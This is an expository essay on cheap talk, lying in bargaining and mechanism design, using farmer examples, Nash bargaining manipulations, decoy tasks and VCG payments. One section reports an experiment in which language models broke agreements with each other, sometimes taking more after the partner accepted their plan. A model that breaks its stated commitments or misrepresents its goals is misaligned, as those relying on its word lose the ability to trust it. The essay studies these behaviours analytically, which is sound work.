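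A very small share of hostile states can be enough to make every state arm. Suppose a state gains 1 if it arms and its neighbour does not, and loses 1,000 if its neighbour arms and it does not. The burden of acquiring new weapons is 0 for the 1% of states that are very tough, 10 for the 10% that are fairly tough and 50 for the 89% that are normal.

1. A very tough state arms whatever it expects.
2. A fairly tough state therefore faces at least a 1% chance of an armed neighbour, which means an expected loss of 10 if it stays unarmed. Weapons cost it 10 but will probably also gain it 1, so it arms.
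3. A normal state now faces at least an 11% chance of an armed neighbour and an expected loss of 110. It would rather spend 50, so it arms too.

All of them arm, and two normal states each end up 50 worse off than if neither had. This resembles the chains of doubt that stop Rubinstein's generals from coordinating, but here there are no faulty messages or noisy readings. The chain does require the states' types to be spread out enough. If every state that wasn't hostile had a trust threshold of 2/3, a 1% chance of meeting a hostile one wouldn't lead any of them to arm.

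Now suppose that each state first calls itself a "dove" or a "hawk", and that very tough and normal states say "dove" while only fairly tough states say "hawk". If both states say "dove", only the very tough arm. If one says "dove" and the other says "hawk", both arm. If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each now knows that the other isn't very tough.

No state would gain by switching words. A normal state loses 15 on average by saying "dove", but would lose 45 by saying "hawk", which would usually lead both sides to arm. A very tough state says "dove" because it hopes to be the only one armed. A fairly tough state loses 9 on average by saying "hawk". If it said "dove", it would not know whether a neighbour that also said "dove" was about to arm, and it would lose at least 9.1 whether or not it armed itself. It therefore accepts a greater chance of an armed neighbour in return for knowing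 what the neighbour will do. With these numbers, both states stay unarmed in 80% of encounters, compared with none when they can't talk.

Aumann's objection assumes that all types want the same thing from a message. In this arms-race game, all types want the other side unarmed, but they differ in how much they would give up to be certain of what it will do. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, when types vary continuously, an arms race can be certain without talk even if hostile types are extremely rare. They also prove that talk allows an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero, provided that hostile types are rare enough.

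That condition is demanding for a state that doesn't know how rare they are. The result also requires the true game to be a stag hunt for most pairs of states. If striking first gives a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk is useless. Talk also can't help if states fear an attack set off by a false alarm, because the problem is then the warning system. As in any cheap-talk game, both sides might also ignore the messages.

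Even when talk works, it doesn't expose the hostile type, who sounds exactly like a peaceful one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British. Britain was unsure of Germany's true strength and thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk.

### Exaggeration in groups

People in a group have a reason to exaggerate what they want, even when their interests don't conflict with the decision-maker's. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, studies a decision-maker who asks the members of a group what they want and then chooses what is best for the group as a whole. Suppose a manager sets one gate for ten farmers, whose ideal settings are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager's best choice is the average of what the farmers seem to want.

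A lone farmer could name his ideal setting and get it. With ten farmers, one who wants 0.6 and says so can expect a setting of only 0.51, because the other nine reports will average about 0.5. If he claims to want 1, he can expect 0.55, which is closer to what he wants. A farmer who wants 0.4 likewise claims to want 0. If everyone does this, the manager can no longer tell mild preferences from strong ones.

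Suppose the manager asks instead, "Do you want the gate more than half open?" A "yes" suggests an ideal of 0.75 on average and raises the expected setting to 0.525, while a "no" lowers it to 0.475. The farmer who wants 0.6 prefers 0.525, so he truthfully says yes. He would like to exaggerate, but he can't do so with a yes-or-no answer. Kawamura shows that this works in a group of any size.

More detailed questions can also work, but in large groups they add very little. With ten farmers and a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", about 97% of them would choose one of the two "strongly" answers in equilibrium, so "strongly agree" would tell the manager little more than "yes".

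Bias also affects yes-or-no answers less when they come from a group. If each of ten farmers wants 0.1 more than is right for his fields, and the manager knows this, the cut-off between "no" and "yes" falls to about 0.39, compared with 0.3 for Tom alone with Ines. The ten farmers' answers remain informative until the bias reaches 0.475, compared with 0.25 for Tom alone. A biased farmer in a group has less to gain from a false "yes" because his answer moves the gate only slightly.

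Kawamura's farmers don't have to contribute anything. When members must contribute, whether they can believe one another depends on what a member gets by not contributing. Dean's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2017), give an example in which each villager privately knows his cost of joining a hunt. The costs are spread evenly from 0 to slightly above 1, and each villager gains 1 if everybody hunts and nothing otherwise. Without talk, nobody hunts, because those with costs above 1 stay at home, which makes others less willing to go, and their reluctance discourages still more villagers. If the villagers first say "yes" or "no" and hunt only when all say "yes", ten villagers with costs of up to 1.01 will hunt 91% of the time.

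The villagers have no reason to lie. A villager whose cost is above 1 doesn't want a hunt that he has to join, and one whose cost is below 1 would cancel a profitable hunt by saying "no". The ten farmers with the long ditch have a harder problem. A farmer who doesn't dig gets 3 if the other nine dig and only 2 if they don't, so he says "yes" whatever he plans to do, and Aumann's objection applies again.

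*Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang, 2020) finds a similar contrast. When a group is paying for a *club good*, which it can withhold from those who don't contribute, enough rounds of talk can lead to an efficient outcome. But talk conveys no information in any equilibrium when the group is paying for a *public good*, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute.

When a project needs only some members to contribute, a member may be tempted to say "no" and leave the work to others. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, had groups of three play a game in which all three benefited if at least two contributed. Players' contributions depended heavily on the messages they received, but the messages they sent followed less of a pattern.

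*How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2017) reports a later experiment with the same group size and threshold, in which each player had a private cost of contributing. Some groups exchanged yes-or-no messages, some exchanged numbers, and some could chat freely by text. Only free chat made the groups significantly more efficient. This may be because three people can settle by chatting which two of them will contribute, whereas three simultaneous messages, however detailed, leave that unsettled.

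### Why people lie less than they could

The theory so far assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them. In experiments on cheap talk, speakers often reveal more and listeners trust them more than this assumption predicts. Researchers call this *overcommunication*, and the standard reference is an experiment Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang published in 2006.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains how such behaviour could arise if lying has a cost. People may dislike lying, fear an audit, or have to work to falsify the evidence. In his model, the cost rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie.

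The escalation between Tom and Ines over the gate stops if larger lies hurt Tom more. Suppose a lie reduces his payoff by *k* times the square of its size, and he can report any number. If Ines subtracts *b*/*k* from his report, he does best to overstate by *b*/*k*. With *k* equal to 1 and his usual bias *b* of 0.1, he adds 0.1, she subtracts it, and she learns *t* exactly. He gains nothing by lying, but he can't stop, because if he reported the truth, she would still subtract 0.1 and set the gate too low.

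Reports usually have an upper limit, though. If Tom can't claim more than 1, the driest values of *t* bunch together at the top of the scale, and Ines can't tell them apart. She can still work out the lower values exactly. Kartik finds that reports approach the truth as Tom loses more by lying, and that they become more inflated and bunch together more as he loses less.

Even a very small penalty may matter a great deal. In *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026), speakers incur a penalty for departing from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Without the penalty, they can convey only broad ranges, as Tom did with "damp" and "dry". With any penalty, however small, there is an equilibrium that reveals almost everything. Speakers incur heavy penalties in that equilibrium because they have to inflate their reports more and more.

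An aversion to lying would explain why some people tell the truth against their interests, but the experiments on promises suggest that this aversion is often mild. Most of Charness's students broke their word in the prisoner's dilemma, where doing so earned them 30 pesetas more if the other player cooperated and 60 more if the other defected. They earned about $10 for a whole session. An aversion to lying also doesn't, by itself, explain why Charness's results differed so much from those of Clark and colleagues. Ines would need to know roughly how reluctant Tom is to lie to her, and she is a neighbour he will meet again, rather than an anonymous partner in a laboratory.

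### Language models that break their agreements

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested cheap talk between AI language models. Two models shared a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each had private projects that needed different mixtures of resources and had different rewards. Each model sent up to five messages to the other, then privately chose what to take. If together they took more of any resource than there was, both got nothing.

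In this game, talk can be very useful even when goals conflict. Suppose one model says it will take six units of stone and leave the other four. If the other believes this and takes four, the speaker loses everything by taking more than six. If the speaker plans to take eight, it is worse off if the other expects it to take only six, because the other would then take four. The announcement therefore passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, as long as the plan uses up all the stone.

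The results broadly support this. When the models' goals conflicted most, talking raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible. Talking also helped when their goals were fully compatible, raising the reward from 57% to 87%, because they still had to avoid choosing plans that needed the same resources. Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Madmoun (2026) in which a channel that carried one word raised cooperation between language models in a stag hunt from 0% to 48%.

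But the models often broke their agreements. An automated judge counted broken agreements in 17% of all rounds and in 42% of the rounds in which the models took too much, though its labels agreed only moderately with people's. Sometimes a model found a better deal for itself after the other had accepted its plan. At other times, it worked out what to take from scratch, apparently without using the split it had proposed.

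Yao and colleagues tested whether hidden goals caused the broken agreements by showing one pair of models each other's projects before they talked. The pair's joint reward rose from 80% to 85% of the best possible, but the rate of broken agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. These were mid-sized models rather than any company's strongest. Still, the result suggests that an agent may tell the truth about its goals and plans and then fail to do what it said, a cause of broken promises that the theory of cheap talk leaves out.

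## Finding where a false account of one's goals pays

Suppose Ines and Tom can make binding agreements. Each tells an arbitrator how much each possible deal is worth to them, and the arbitrator picks a deal by a fixed rule. No money changes hands. A lie then helps the liar only if it leads the arbitrator to pick a deal the liar prefers, so we can calculate which lies help.

The best-known rule is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. For each deal, the arbitrator calculates each agent's gain over the disagreement point and multiplies the two gains, then picks the deal with the largest product. If Ines multiplied all her utilities by 100, every product would be 100 times larger and the arbitrator would still pick the same deal, so the arbitrator doesn't need to convert one agent's utilities to the other's scale.

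In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) list the five conditions from which Nash derived the rule. The rule must leave nobody worse off than with no deal, choose a Pareto efficient deal, and give equal gains to agents in symmetrical positions. Its choice must also stay the same if the unit or zero point of a utility scale changes, or if deals that the arbitrator would not have picked are removed. Nash proved that no other rule meets all five conditions. None of them concerns honesty, and the rule rewards several kinds of lie.

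### Claiming not to mind risk

Suppose Ines and Tom have to divide a tank of water, and get none of it if they can't agree. Each obviously wants as much as possible, so neither can lie about that, but they can lie about their attitudes to risk. Ines is *risk-averse*. Her utility is the square root of her share, so she would accept a quarter of the tank for certain instead of a 50% chance of getting it all. Tom is *risk-neutral*, and his utility equals his share.

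If both are honest and Ines gets a share *x*, the product is √*x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 1/3. She gets less than half because, at an even split, making her share 1% larger would raise her utility by only 0.5% and lower Tom's by 1%. Moving water to Tom therefore increases the product until Ines is down to a third.

Now suppose Ines claims to be risk-neutral too. The product becomes *x*(1 − *x*), and she gets half. If Tom were as risk-averse as she is and said so, the same lie would raise her share from half to two-thirds. Crawford and Varian (1979) found that this is true in general in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. According to the summary in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), each agent does best to claim the least risk-averse utility function that fits its preferences, whatever the other agent claims. With a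 single good, both claim to be risk-neutral and they split it equally.

This kind of lie moves some water from Tom to Ines without wasting any. Ines can gain from it because she has some risk aversion to hide.

The result assumes that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why an agent willing to lie about its utility function would respect this limit. Without it, the two claims may leave the Nash solution undefined, in which case Gómez assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything. Under these rules, no claim is best against every other claim, and any split that gives Ines between a quarter and a half of the tank can be an equilibrium.

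An agent that can commit to a claim first has an advantage. Suppose Tom declares that three-quarters of the tank is worth only half as much to him as the whole. When the Nash solution is defined, it gives each side at least half the utility it declared for getting everything. Tom therefore gets at least three-quarters, and Ines gets at most a quarter unless she makes a claim that leads to the coin toss. The toss is worth exactly as much to her as a quarter of the tank, so she has no reason to force it.

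### Claiming to want the other good

With more than one good, agents can also lie about which they prefer. Suppose an irrigation cooperative offers Ines and Tom a load of hay and a load of compost, but only if they agree on how to divide them. Ines values the hay at 6 and the compost at 4. Tom values the hay at 4 and the compost at 6. A fraction of a load is worth that fraction of its value. If both are honest, Ines gets the hay and Tom gets the compost, and each gains 6.

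Suppose Ines says that the hay is worth 4.1 to her and the compost 5.9. She still seems slightly keener on hay than Tom, so she still gets all of it. But she now appears to be doing badly out of the deal, so the arbitrator gives her some compost to make up for it. If she gets a fraction *y* of the compost, the product is (4.1 + 5.9*y*) × 6(1 − *y*), which is largest when *y* is about 0.15. By her true values, she gains 6 + 4 × 0.15, or about 6.6, and Tom gains about 5.1.

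A milder lie would not have worked. If she had claimed 5.5 for hay and 4.5 for compost, she would have got only the hay, as she does by being honest. To gain anything, she has to say that she prefers compost.

Tom can tell the reverse lie, claiming 5.9 for hay and 4.1 for compost. If both lie, the arbitrator gives Ines the compost and Tom the hay. Each appears to gain 5.9 but really gains 4, which is less than the 5 each would get by splitting both loads evenly.

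| | Tom is honest | Tom lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines is honest** | 6, 6 | 5.1, 6.6 |
| **Ines lies** | 6.6, 5.1 | 4, 4 |

Game theorists call a game with this structure *Chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Ines does better by lying if Tom is honest, but she does better by being honest if he lies (5.1 rather than 4), so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. If she has to choose between these two reports without knowing which Tom will make, she should lie only if she is at least 64% sure that he will be honest.

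Agents that can predict each other's lies may avoid the bad outcome. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, compared what liars can get with what they would get in a market. Suppose each farmer had the same amount of play money and bought what they truly wanted. Suppose also that prices were set so that the farmers together bought exactly the hay and compost available. Economists call the resulting division an *equal-income competitive equilibrium*. Sobel proved that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash solution, every such division can also be an equilibrium when both sides choose what utilities to declare.

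In the example, these divisions range from about 6.7 for Ines and 5 for Tom, through 6 each, to 5 for Ines and about 6.7 for Tom. To reach 6 each, both could claim to value the hay and the compost equally. Many divisions then tie for the largest product. Sobel lets the agents propose how to break ties, and here both can propose that Ines take the hay, which gives the same division as if both had been honest. To reach 6.7 and 5, Ines claims exactly Tom's values, 4 and 6, while Tom is honest. He can't get more than 5 by lying, because her claim ensures that she gets at least half of the two loads' total value to him.

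Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to more than two agents. A similar result holds for public goods like the farmers' well, where the agents bargain over how much to build and who pays. The agents' true values again determine a set of efficient outcomes that lying agents can reach, and in these outcomes each agent pays its own price for the good.

No single lie is best against everything the other side might say, so these results are less reassuring than they may sound. Ines and Tom need claims that fit together, and if each tells the lie that would work against an honest partner, they get 4 each. Kıbrıs notes that lying can leave everyone worse off than another deal would.

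### How much an informed liar can take

In *Lying in negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong considers the worst case, in which only one side lies. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a bargaining rule that depends only on their utilities and the disagreement point. Armstrong calls an outcome *admissible* if the rule would pick it given the honest side's true utilities and some utility function the liar could have. An informed liar can then get whichever admissible outcome it likes best by claiming to have the utility function that produces it.

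Under the Nash solution, the admissible outcomes include every deal that leaves both sides even slightly better off than no deal. The same is true of the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Tom can therefore take far more than the 6.7 he could get by lying about which good he prefers. Suppose he reports his values for hay and compost truthfully but says that hauling his share home would cost him 8, when it would really cost nothing. Any share worth less than 8 to him would then seem worse than no deal. If Ines gets a fraction *x* of the hay, her gain is 6*x* and Tom's stated gain is 2 − 4*x*. The product of these gains is largest when *x* is 1/4, so Ines gains 1.5 and Tom's actual gain is 9. If he claimed a hauling cost of just under 10, he would get almost everything.

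In the earlier examples, Ines was safe from this because any amount of hay or compost had to be better than nothing. As long as Tom's claims must respect that and can't express a liking for risk, the property that Gómez uses guarantees Ines at least half of her declared utility for both loads, which is 5 out of 10. How much an honest agent can lose therefore depends on which lies the other side can tell without being obviously absurd.

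*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, an earlier post by Armstrong, finds that such lies can still work when the disagreement point is fixed from outside, so that neither side can influence it. In the hauling example, everyone already knows that no deal means no hay and no compost, but Tom's lie works by making the other deals look worse in comparison.

Armstrong's argument leaves room for cases where lying gains nothing, because honesty may already produce the outcome the liar likes best. Suppose the arbitrator tosses a coin and lets the winner decide everything. If Tom wins, he can do no better than to say truthfully that he wants both loads. But under this rule each farmer gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5, when they could each have had 6.

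Armstrong suspects that only variants of this *random dictator* rule are immune to lying, and that such rules give up most of the gains from trade. That seems too strong. The farmers could each start with half of everything, and the arbitrator could offer one fixed trade, half a load of hay for half a load of compost, which goes ahead only if both accept. Neither can gain by answering falsely, and both accept and end up with 6 each. The weakness is that someone has to set the terms without knowing what the farmers want. If Tom slightly preferred hay, he would refuse this trade even though he and Ines could both gain at a different rate.

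Armstrong proposes four remedies and thinks that people commonly use all but the first.

1. Use only rules that are hard to exploit, accepting a loss of some gains from trade.
2. Find out what the other side really wants, by studying its history and reactions or, if it is a program, its code. An agent can also refuse to deal with those who make this difficult.
3. Hide one's own utility function.
4. Deal with many partners at once, so that a liar needs one false utility function that works against all of them.

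The third remedy works better than it might seem to. Ines's claim of 4.1 and 5.9 was safe only because she knew Tom's values. If the hay and the compost were each worth 5 to him, the arbitrator would give him the hay and leave her the compost, and she would gain 4 instead of the 6 she would have gained by telling the truth. If Tom was sure to be honest and his values could only be 5 and 5 or 4 and 6, she would need to be about 77% sure they were 4 and 6 before the lie was worth telling. The farmers can hide their values from each other by submitting their reports at the same time, though this helps less when one of them can guess the other's preferences by observing the other's farm.

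Where money can change hands, there is another option, which is to charge agents in a way that removes the gain from lying.

### Letters that do not exist

In some negotiations, each agent has a list of jobs to do, and the agents can save effort by swapping jobs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study this with agents that deliver letters. Each agent starts at the post office, visits all its addresses and returns, and wants to travel as little as possible. The agents can exchange letters before they leave without adding to their travel. Everyone knows the roads, but each agent knows only its own letters, so it can lie only about which letters it has.

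An agent can lie in three basic ways. It can hide a letter, invent a *phantom* letter that it can't produce if asked, or invent a *decoy*, a false letter that it can produce on demand, perhaps by writing one on the spot.

Suppose Ines and Tom each have letters for the same two houses, one a kilometre from the post office and the other two kilometres away in the opposite direction. Alone, each would travel 6 km. Together, each can take one house. Whoever goes to the near house travels 2 km and saves 4, and whoever goes to the far house travels 4 km and saves 2. The product of their savings, which the Nash solution maximises, is the same either way, so they choose at random, and each saves 3 km on average.

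Now suppose Ines hides her letter for the near house. She seems to have only a 4 km trip to the far house, so sending her there would appear to save her nothing. The only division that appears to help both sends her to the near house and Tom to the far one. She delivers Tom's letter to the near house along with her own. She saves 4 km for certain, and Tom saves 2.

This lie no longer helps Ines if she and Tom hold a lottery in which one of them delivers everything, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an *all-or-nothing deal*. When both are honest, each has an even chance of making the 6 km round, and each again saves 3 km on average. If Ines hides the near letter, her stated trip is 4 km and Tom's is 6 km. To give each the same apparent saving of 2 km, Ines goes with probability 1/3. But whenever Tom goes, she still has to deliver the hidden letter herself, so she travels 3.33 km on average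 and saves 2.67 km, less than the 3 km she would have saved by being honest.

The lottery also makes phantom letters risky, because Tom may win the whole job and ask for them. A large enough penalty then deters Ines from inventing any. If the agents instead divide the letters, she can invent one for an address so remote that Tom would never agree to go there, so he never finds out. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, this raises the liar's saving from 3 to 4.

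Decoys are harder to deal with. Suppose all the addresses lie on a ring road 7 km long. Ines's own round is 6 km, because she can take a short cut home past a house she has no letter for. Tom's is 4 km. A joint round covers the whole ring, so together they save 3 km, or 1.5 km each. To share the saving equally, the lottery gives Ines the job with probability 9/14.

If Ines plants a decoy letter for the house on the short cut, her own round is still 6 km, but the joint round doesn't pass that house, so it appears to grow from 7 km to 9. Her probability of getting the job in the lottery falls slightly, to 11/18, and when she gets it she skips the decoy and travels 7 km. Her average saving rises from 1.5 km to 1.72, while Tom's falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so he loses more than four times as much as she gains. His loss is partly due to the pointless 2 km detour he sometimes makes.

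Ines doesn't need to know Tom's addresses to do this. The probability that she gets the job is

1/2 + (her round − his round) / (2 × joint round).

If her round is longer than his, anything that lengthens the joint round but not her own lowers this probability towards 1/2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent can construct a decoy that does this, and that may help it and never harms it, if it knows only that its own jobs take more work than the other's. Armstrong's liar needed to know the honest side's utility function, whereas this agent needs only that comparison.

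Whether a lie can pay depends on how the costs of jobs combine as well as on the type of deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- Costs are *subadditive* if doing two lists of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately. This is true of letter rounds on any road map, as long as the carriers have to return to the post office.
- Costs are *concave* if an extra job never adds more to a list than it would add to part of that list. This is true of letter rounds when the roads have no loops, and of searches in a shared database. The ring road breaks this condition, because the decoy adds nothing to Ines's round but 2 km to the joint one.
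- Costs are *modular* if the only saving from combining two lists comes from the jobs that appear on both. An example is sending faxes, where each number costs the same to call whatever other numbers are on the list.

The agents can also combine a division with a lottery by splitting the letters into two rounds and drawing lots for who does each round. The table shows which lies can benefit the liar in each case.

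| Costs | Division of the jobs | Division plus lottery | All-or-nothing lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding, decoy, and phantom if unpunished | Decoy, and phantom if unpunished |
| Concave | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding | None |
| Modular | Hiding | Hiding | None |

An all-or-nothing lottery is therefore the safest type of deal, and with concave costs it removes every reason to lie. But each agent has to be able to do all the jobs, and to care only about its average cost, not the risk of having to do them all.

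Yagodnick and Rosenschein, in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, find the same pattern with more than two agents. When three agents share a ring road, a decoy raises the liar's average saving from 2.33 to 2.62 and lowers each of the others' from 2.33 to 1.67. Hiding still benefits the liar when the agents combine a division with a lottery, raising its saving from 6.67 to 6.96 in an example with modular costs.

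Larger groups have a further problem, even if everyone is honest. The Nash solution divides the savings from these lotteries equally, although some members may contribute nothing to them. Yagodnick and Rosenschein describe three agents, two with identical letters and one whose only letter is for somewhere else. The three save 8 km in total and get 2.67 km each. But the two with identical letters could save the same 8 km without the third and get 4 km each, so they have a reason to leave.

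The letter carriers never interfere with each other, but when agents' goals conflict, they can also lie about how much a goal matters to them. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars meeting at a crossroads. Each driver can tell from the other's lane where the other car is going, but not how urgent the trip is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant way of using agents' statements about what their goals are worth. The strict one gives agents less reason to depart from the agreed strategy, but the tolerant one produces more efficient deals.

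### What would have happened anyway

All these rules measure an agent's gain from the disagreement point, so agents may also lie about what they would do without a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) examines this problem in deals between people with different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and her friend Paul cares about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other thinks important, and both think the world is better for it.

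Victoria needs to trust Paul in two ways. *Factual trust* is trust that he has stopped eating meat. *Counterfactual trust* is trust that he would not have stopped without the deal. If he was about to become a vegetarian for his health, he can keep the deal and she still gets nothing for her money.

Suppose she would pay up to $1,000 a year to turn a meat-eater into a vegetarian, and the deal costs her $400. If she is certain that Paul will keep to it, she should accept only if she is at least 40% sure that he would otherwise keep eating meat. If she thinks there is only an 80% chance that he will keep to it, she needs to be at least 50% sure.

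Paul and Victoria can build factual trust in familiar ways. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts, and either of them can end the deal if the other stops complying. They can also each deposit money that they lose if they break the agreement, which may keep them honest even if cheating is hard to detect.

Ord thinks contract law cannot provide counterfactual trust, because no receipt shows what someone would have done without the deal. Paul himself may not know what he would have eaten, and the longer the deal lasts, the harder this is to say.

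Counterfactual trust is rarely an issue in ordinary trade, because nobody thinks the greengrocer would have given the vegetables away. It can be a serious issue between friends, because a friend might well have done the favour for nothing. But friends may also be better at judging each other's sincerity, and Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest to achieve in short deals between friends or people of known good character.

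In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to charity, hers to a group that campaigns for gun rights and his to one that campaigns for gun control. Since their donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. But if Rebecca had meant to give to Oxfam all along, she could have made up the plan to fund gun rights to draw Christopher's money away from the gun-control charity. Making her hand over the $1,000 in advance would prove that she had the money, but not where she would have given it without the agreement.

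A website called Repledge planned to arrange swaps like this between supporters of the two main American parties before the 2012 presidential election, but it closed before making any. It would have sent most of the matched donations to charities and any unmatched surplus to the party whose supporters had given more. That would have made a false pledge risky, because a donor who really wanted to support a charity might have paid for a political campaign instead.

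## Choosing payment rules that reward true reports

When agents can pay each other, the designer of their agreement can try to set the payments so that no agent gains by lying. The designer has a huge number of possible rules to choose from, including ones where agents bid, haggle over several rounds or vote. The *revelation principle* lets the designer ignore almost all of them. It states that any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism (a set of rules) is also an equilibrium outcome of a mechanism in which each agent truthfully reports its type, meaning its private information, such as its goals and capabilities.

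The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches the proof. Suppose that under some rule Tom always does best to understate the value of the water by 20. A broker could ask him for the true figure, subtract 20 and apply the old rule. Lying to the broker could only get Tom results that he could have had under the old rule and didn't want. He therefore tells the truth, and the outcome is the same as before.

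If the old rule sometimes left a worthwhile well undug, the broker does too. The principle is mainly useful for showing what can't be done, because if no truthful mechanism can achieve a result, no mechanism can.

It also doesn't guarantee that the truthful equilibrium is the only one. Robert Wilson found in 1979 that in some auctions of a divisible good, bidders can share the good at a very low price. Each bidder offers high prices for any amount less than the share he expects, which deters the others from trying to take more. In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out when a designer can rule out every bad equilibrium, at first for agents who know each other's types.

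The principle also doesn't ensure that anyone will follow the rules. If the highest bidder in an auction pays the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to misstate what the object is worth to them, because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price. But a seller who sees bids of 10 and 8 could add a false bid of 9.90 to raise the price from 8 to 9.90. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) observes that much of auction theory leaves cheating by sellers and collusion between bidders to outside enforcement. It cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are working for the seller.

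### Charging each agent for the shortfall

Suppose Ines, Tom and a third farmer, Ruth, are considering a pump that costs 90. It is worth 55 to Ines, 40 to Tom and 10 to Ruth, so the group would gain 15 by buying it. Before 1970, economists generally thought that no rule could get people to reveal such values. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 showed that a rule could, building on an idea that William Vickrey had applied to auctions in 1961.

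The farmers report their values and buy the pump if the reports add up to at least its cost of 90. Each farmer then pays whatever part of the cost the other two farmers' reports don't cover. Tom and Ruth report 50 between them, so Ines pays 40. Ines and Ruth report 65, so Tom pays 25. Ines and Tom report 95, which is more than the pump costs, so Ruth pays nothing.

Ines's report can't change her price of 40. It only affects whether they buy the pump, which they do if she reports 40 or more. If she reports 45, she still pays 40. If she reports 35, they don't buy the pump and she misses a gain of 15. If the pump were worth only 30 to her, claiming 55 would make her pay 40 for it. A true report is therefore best for her whatever Tom and Ruth report. Game theorists call such a report a *dominant strategy*. This is a stronger condition than incentive compatibility, which only requires a true report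 to be best when the others are truthful.

The trouble is that the payments come to 65, so 25 of the cost is missing.

Clarke's version avoids a deficit. Each farmer pays an equal share of 30, plus a tax if their report changes the decision. After paying 30, Ines would be 25 ahead, Tom 10 ahead and Ruth 20 behind. Without Ines, the pump would leave the other two 10 worse off in total, so they wouldn't buy it. Her report changes the decision and costs them 10, so she pays a tax of 10. Tom's and Ruth's reports don't change the decision, so they pay no tax.

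| | Value | Pays under shortfall rule | Gain | Pays under Clarke's rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 55 | 40 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Tom | 40 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Ruth | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Total | 105 | 65 | 40 | 100 | 5 |

The farmers have now raised 10 too much, and they can't hand it back without giving Ruth a reason to lie. If they split each farmer's tax between the other two, Ruth would get 5 of Ines's 10. But if she reported 0 instead of her true 10, they would still buy the pump, Ines's tax would rise to 20, and Tom would owe a tax of 5, so Ruth would get 12.5. To keep her honest, the group has to give the 10 to someone outside it. Ruth also loses 20, so she would rather not have taken part.

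### Why some money is always left over or missing

Both rules belong to the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) family. Under any VCG rule, an agent's gain equals the whole group's gain minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The group's gain here counts the agent's own true value and the others' reported values. Each agent therefore wants the decision that is best for the group, and gets it by reporting truthfully. The two rules differ only in the amount they subtract, which for Ines, Tom and Ruth is 0, 0 and 5 under the shortfall rule and 0, 5 and 35 under Clarke's.

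In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of Bengt Holmström's theorem that, under weak assumptions, only Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and always pick the efficient outcome. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) restates the classic result that Clarke's rule never runs a deficit, but that VCG rules can't balance the budget in general.

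The original well, which cost 100, shows why. A VCG rule would give Ines the total gain minus some amount *a* that depends on Tom's report, and Tom the total gain minus some amount *b* that depends on hers. For the budget to balance, their gains must add up to the total gain, so *a* + *b* must equal the total gain for every pair of values. If the water is worth 90 to Ines and 70 to Tom, the total gain is 60. If it is worth 40 to her and 20 to him, they don't dig, and the gain is 0. The two *a*s and two *b*s in these cases must therefore add up to 60. The same four amounts also apply when the water is worth 90 to Ines and 20 to Tom, and when it is worth 40 to her and 70 to him. The gain is 10 in each of those cases, so the four amounts would also have to add up to 20, which is impossible.

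A designer can still return part of the surplus, as long as no agent's refund depends on its own report. For example, Ruth's refund could be based on a guess at the total, made by replacing her report with a randomly chosen report from another farmer. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) measures such rules by the share of the greatest possible total value that they guarantee the agents. This value includes the money the agents keep if they don't build. The best rule for three agents guarantees two-thirds. Guo proves that a rule that repeatedly estimates and corrects the error in the guess can guarantee a share that approaches 100% as the group grows. However, the share rises extremely slowly, and the proof doesn't require that everyone gain by taking part.

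The farmers could instead agree to buy the pump only if all three accept a charge of 30 each. This balances the budget and keeps participation voluntary, and nobody gains by answering falsely. But Ruth refuses, so the group misses out on a gain of 15. In general, no payment rule can guarantee truthful reports, an efficient decision, a balanced budget and voluntary participation all at once.

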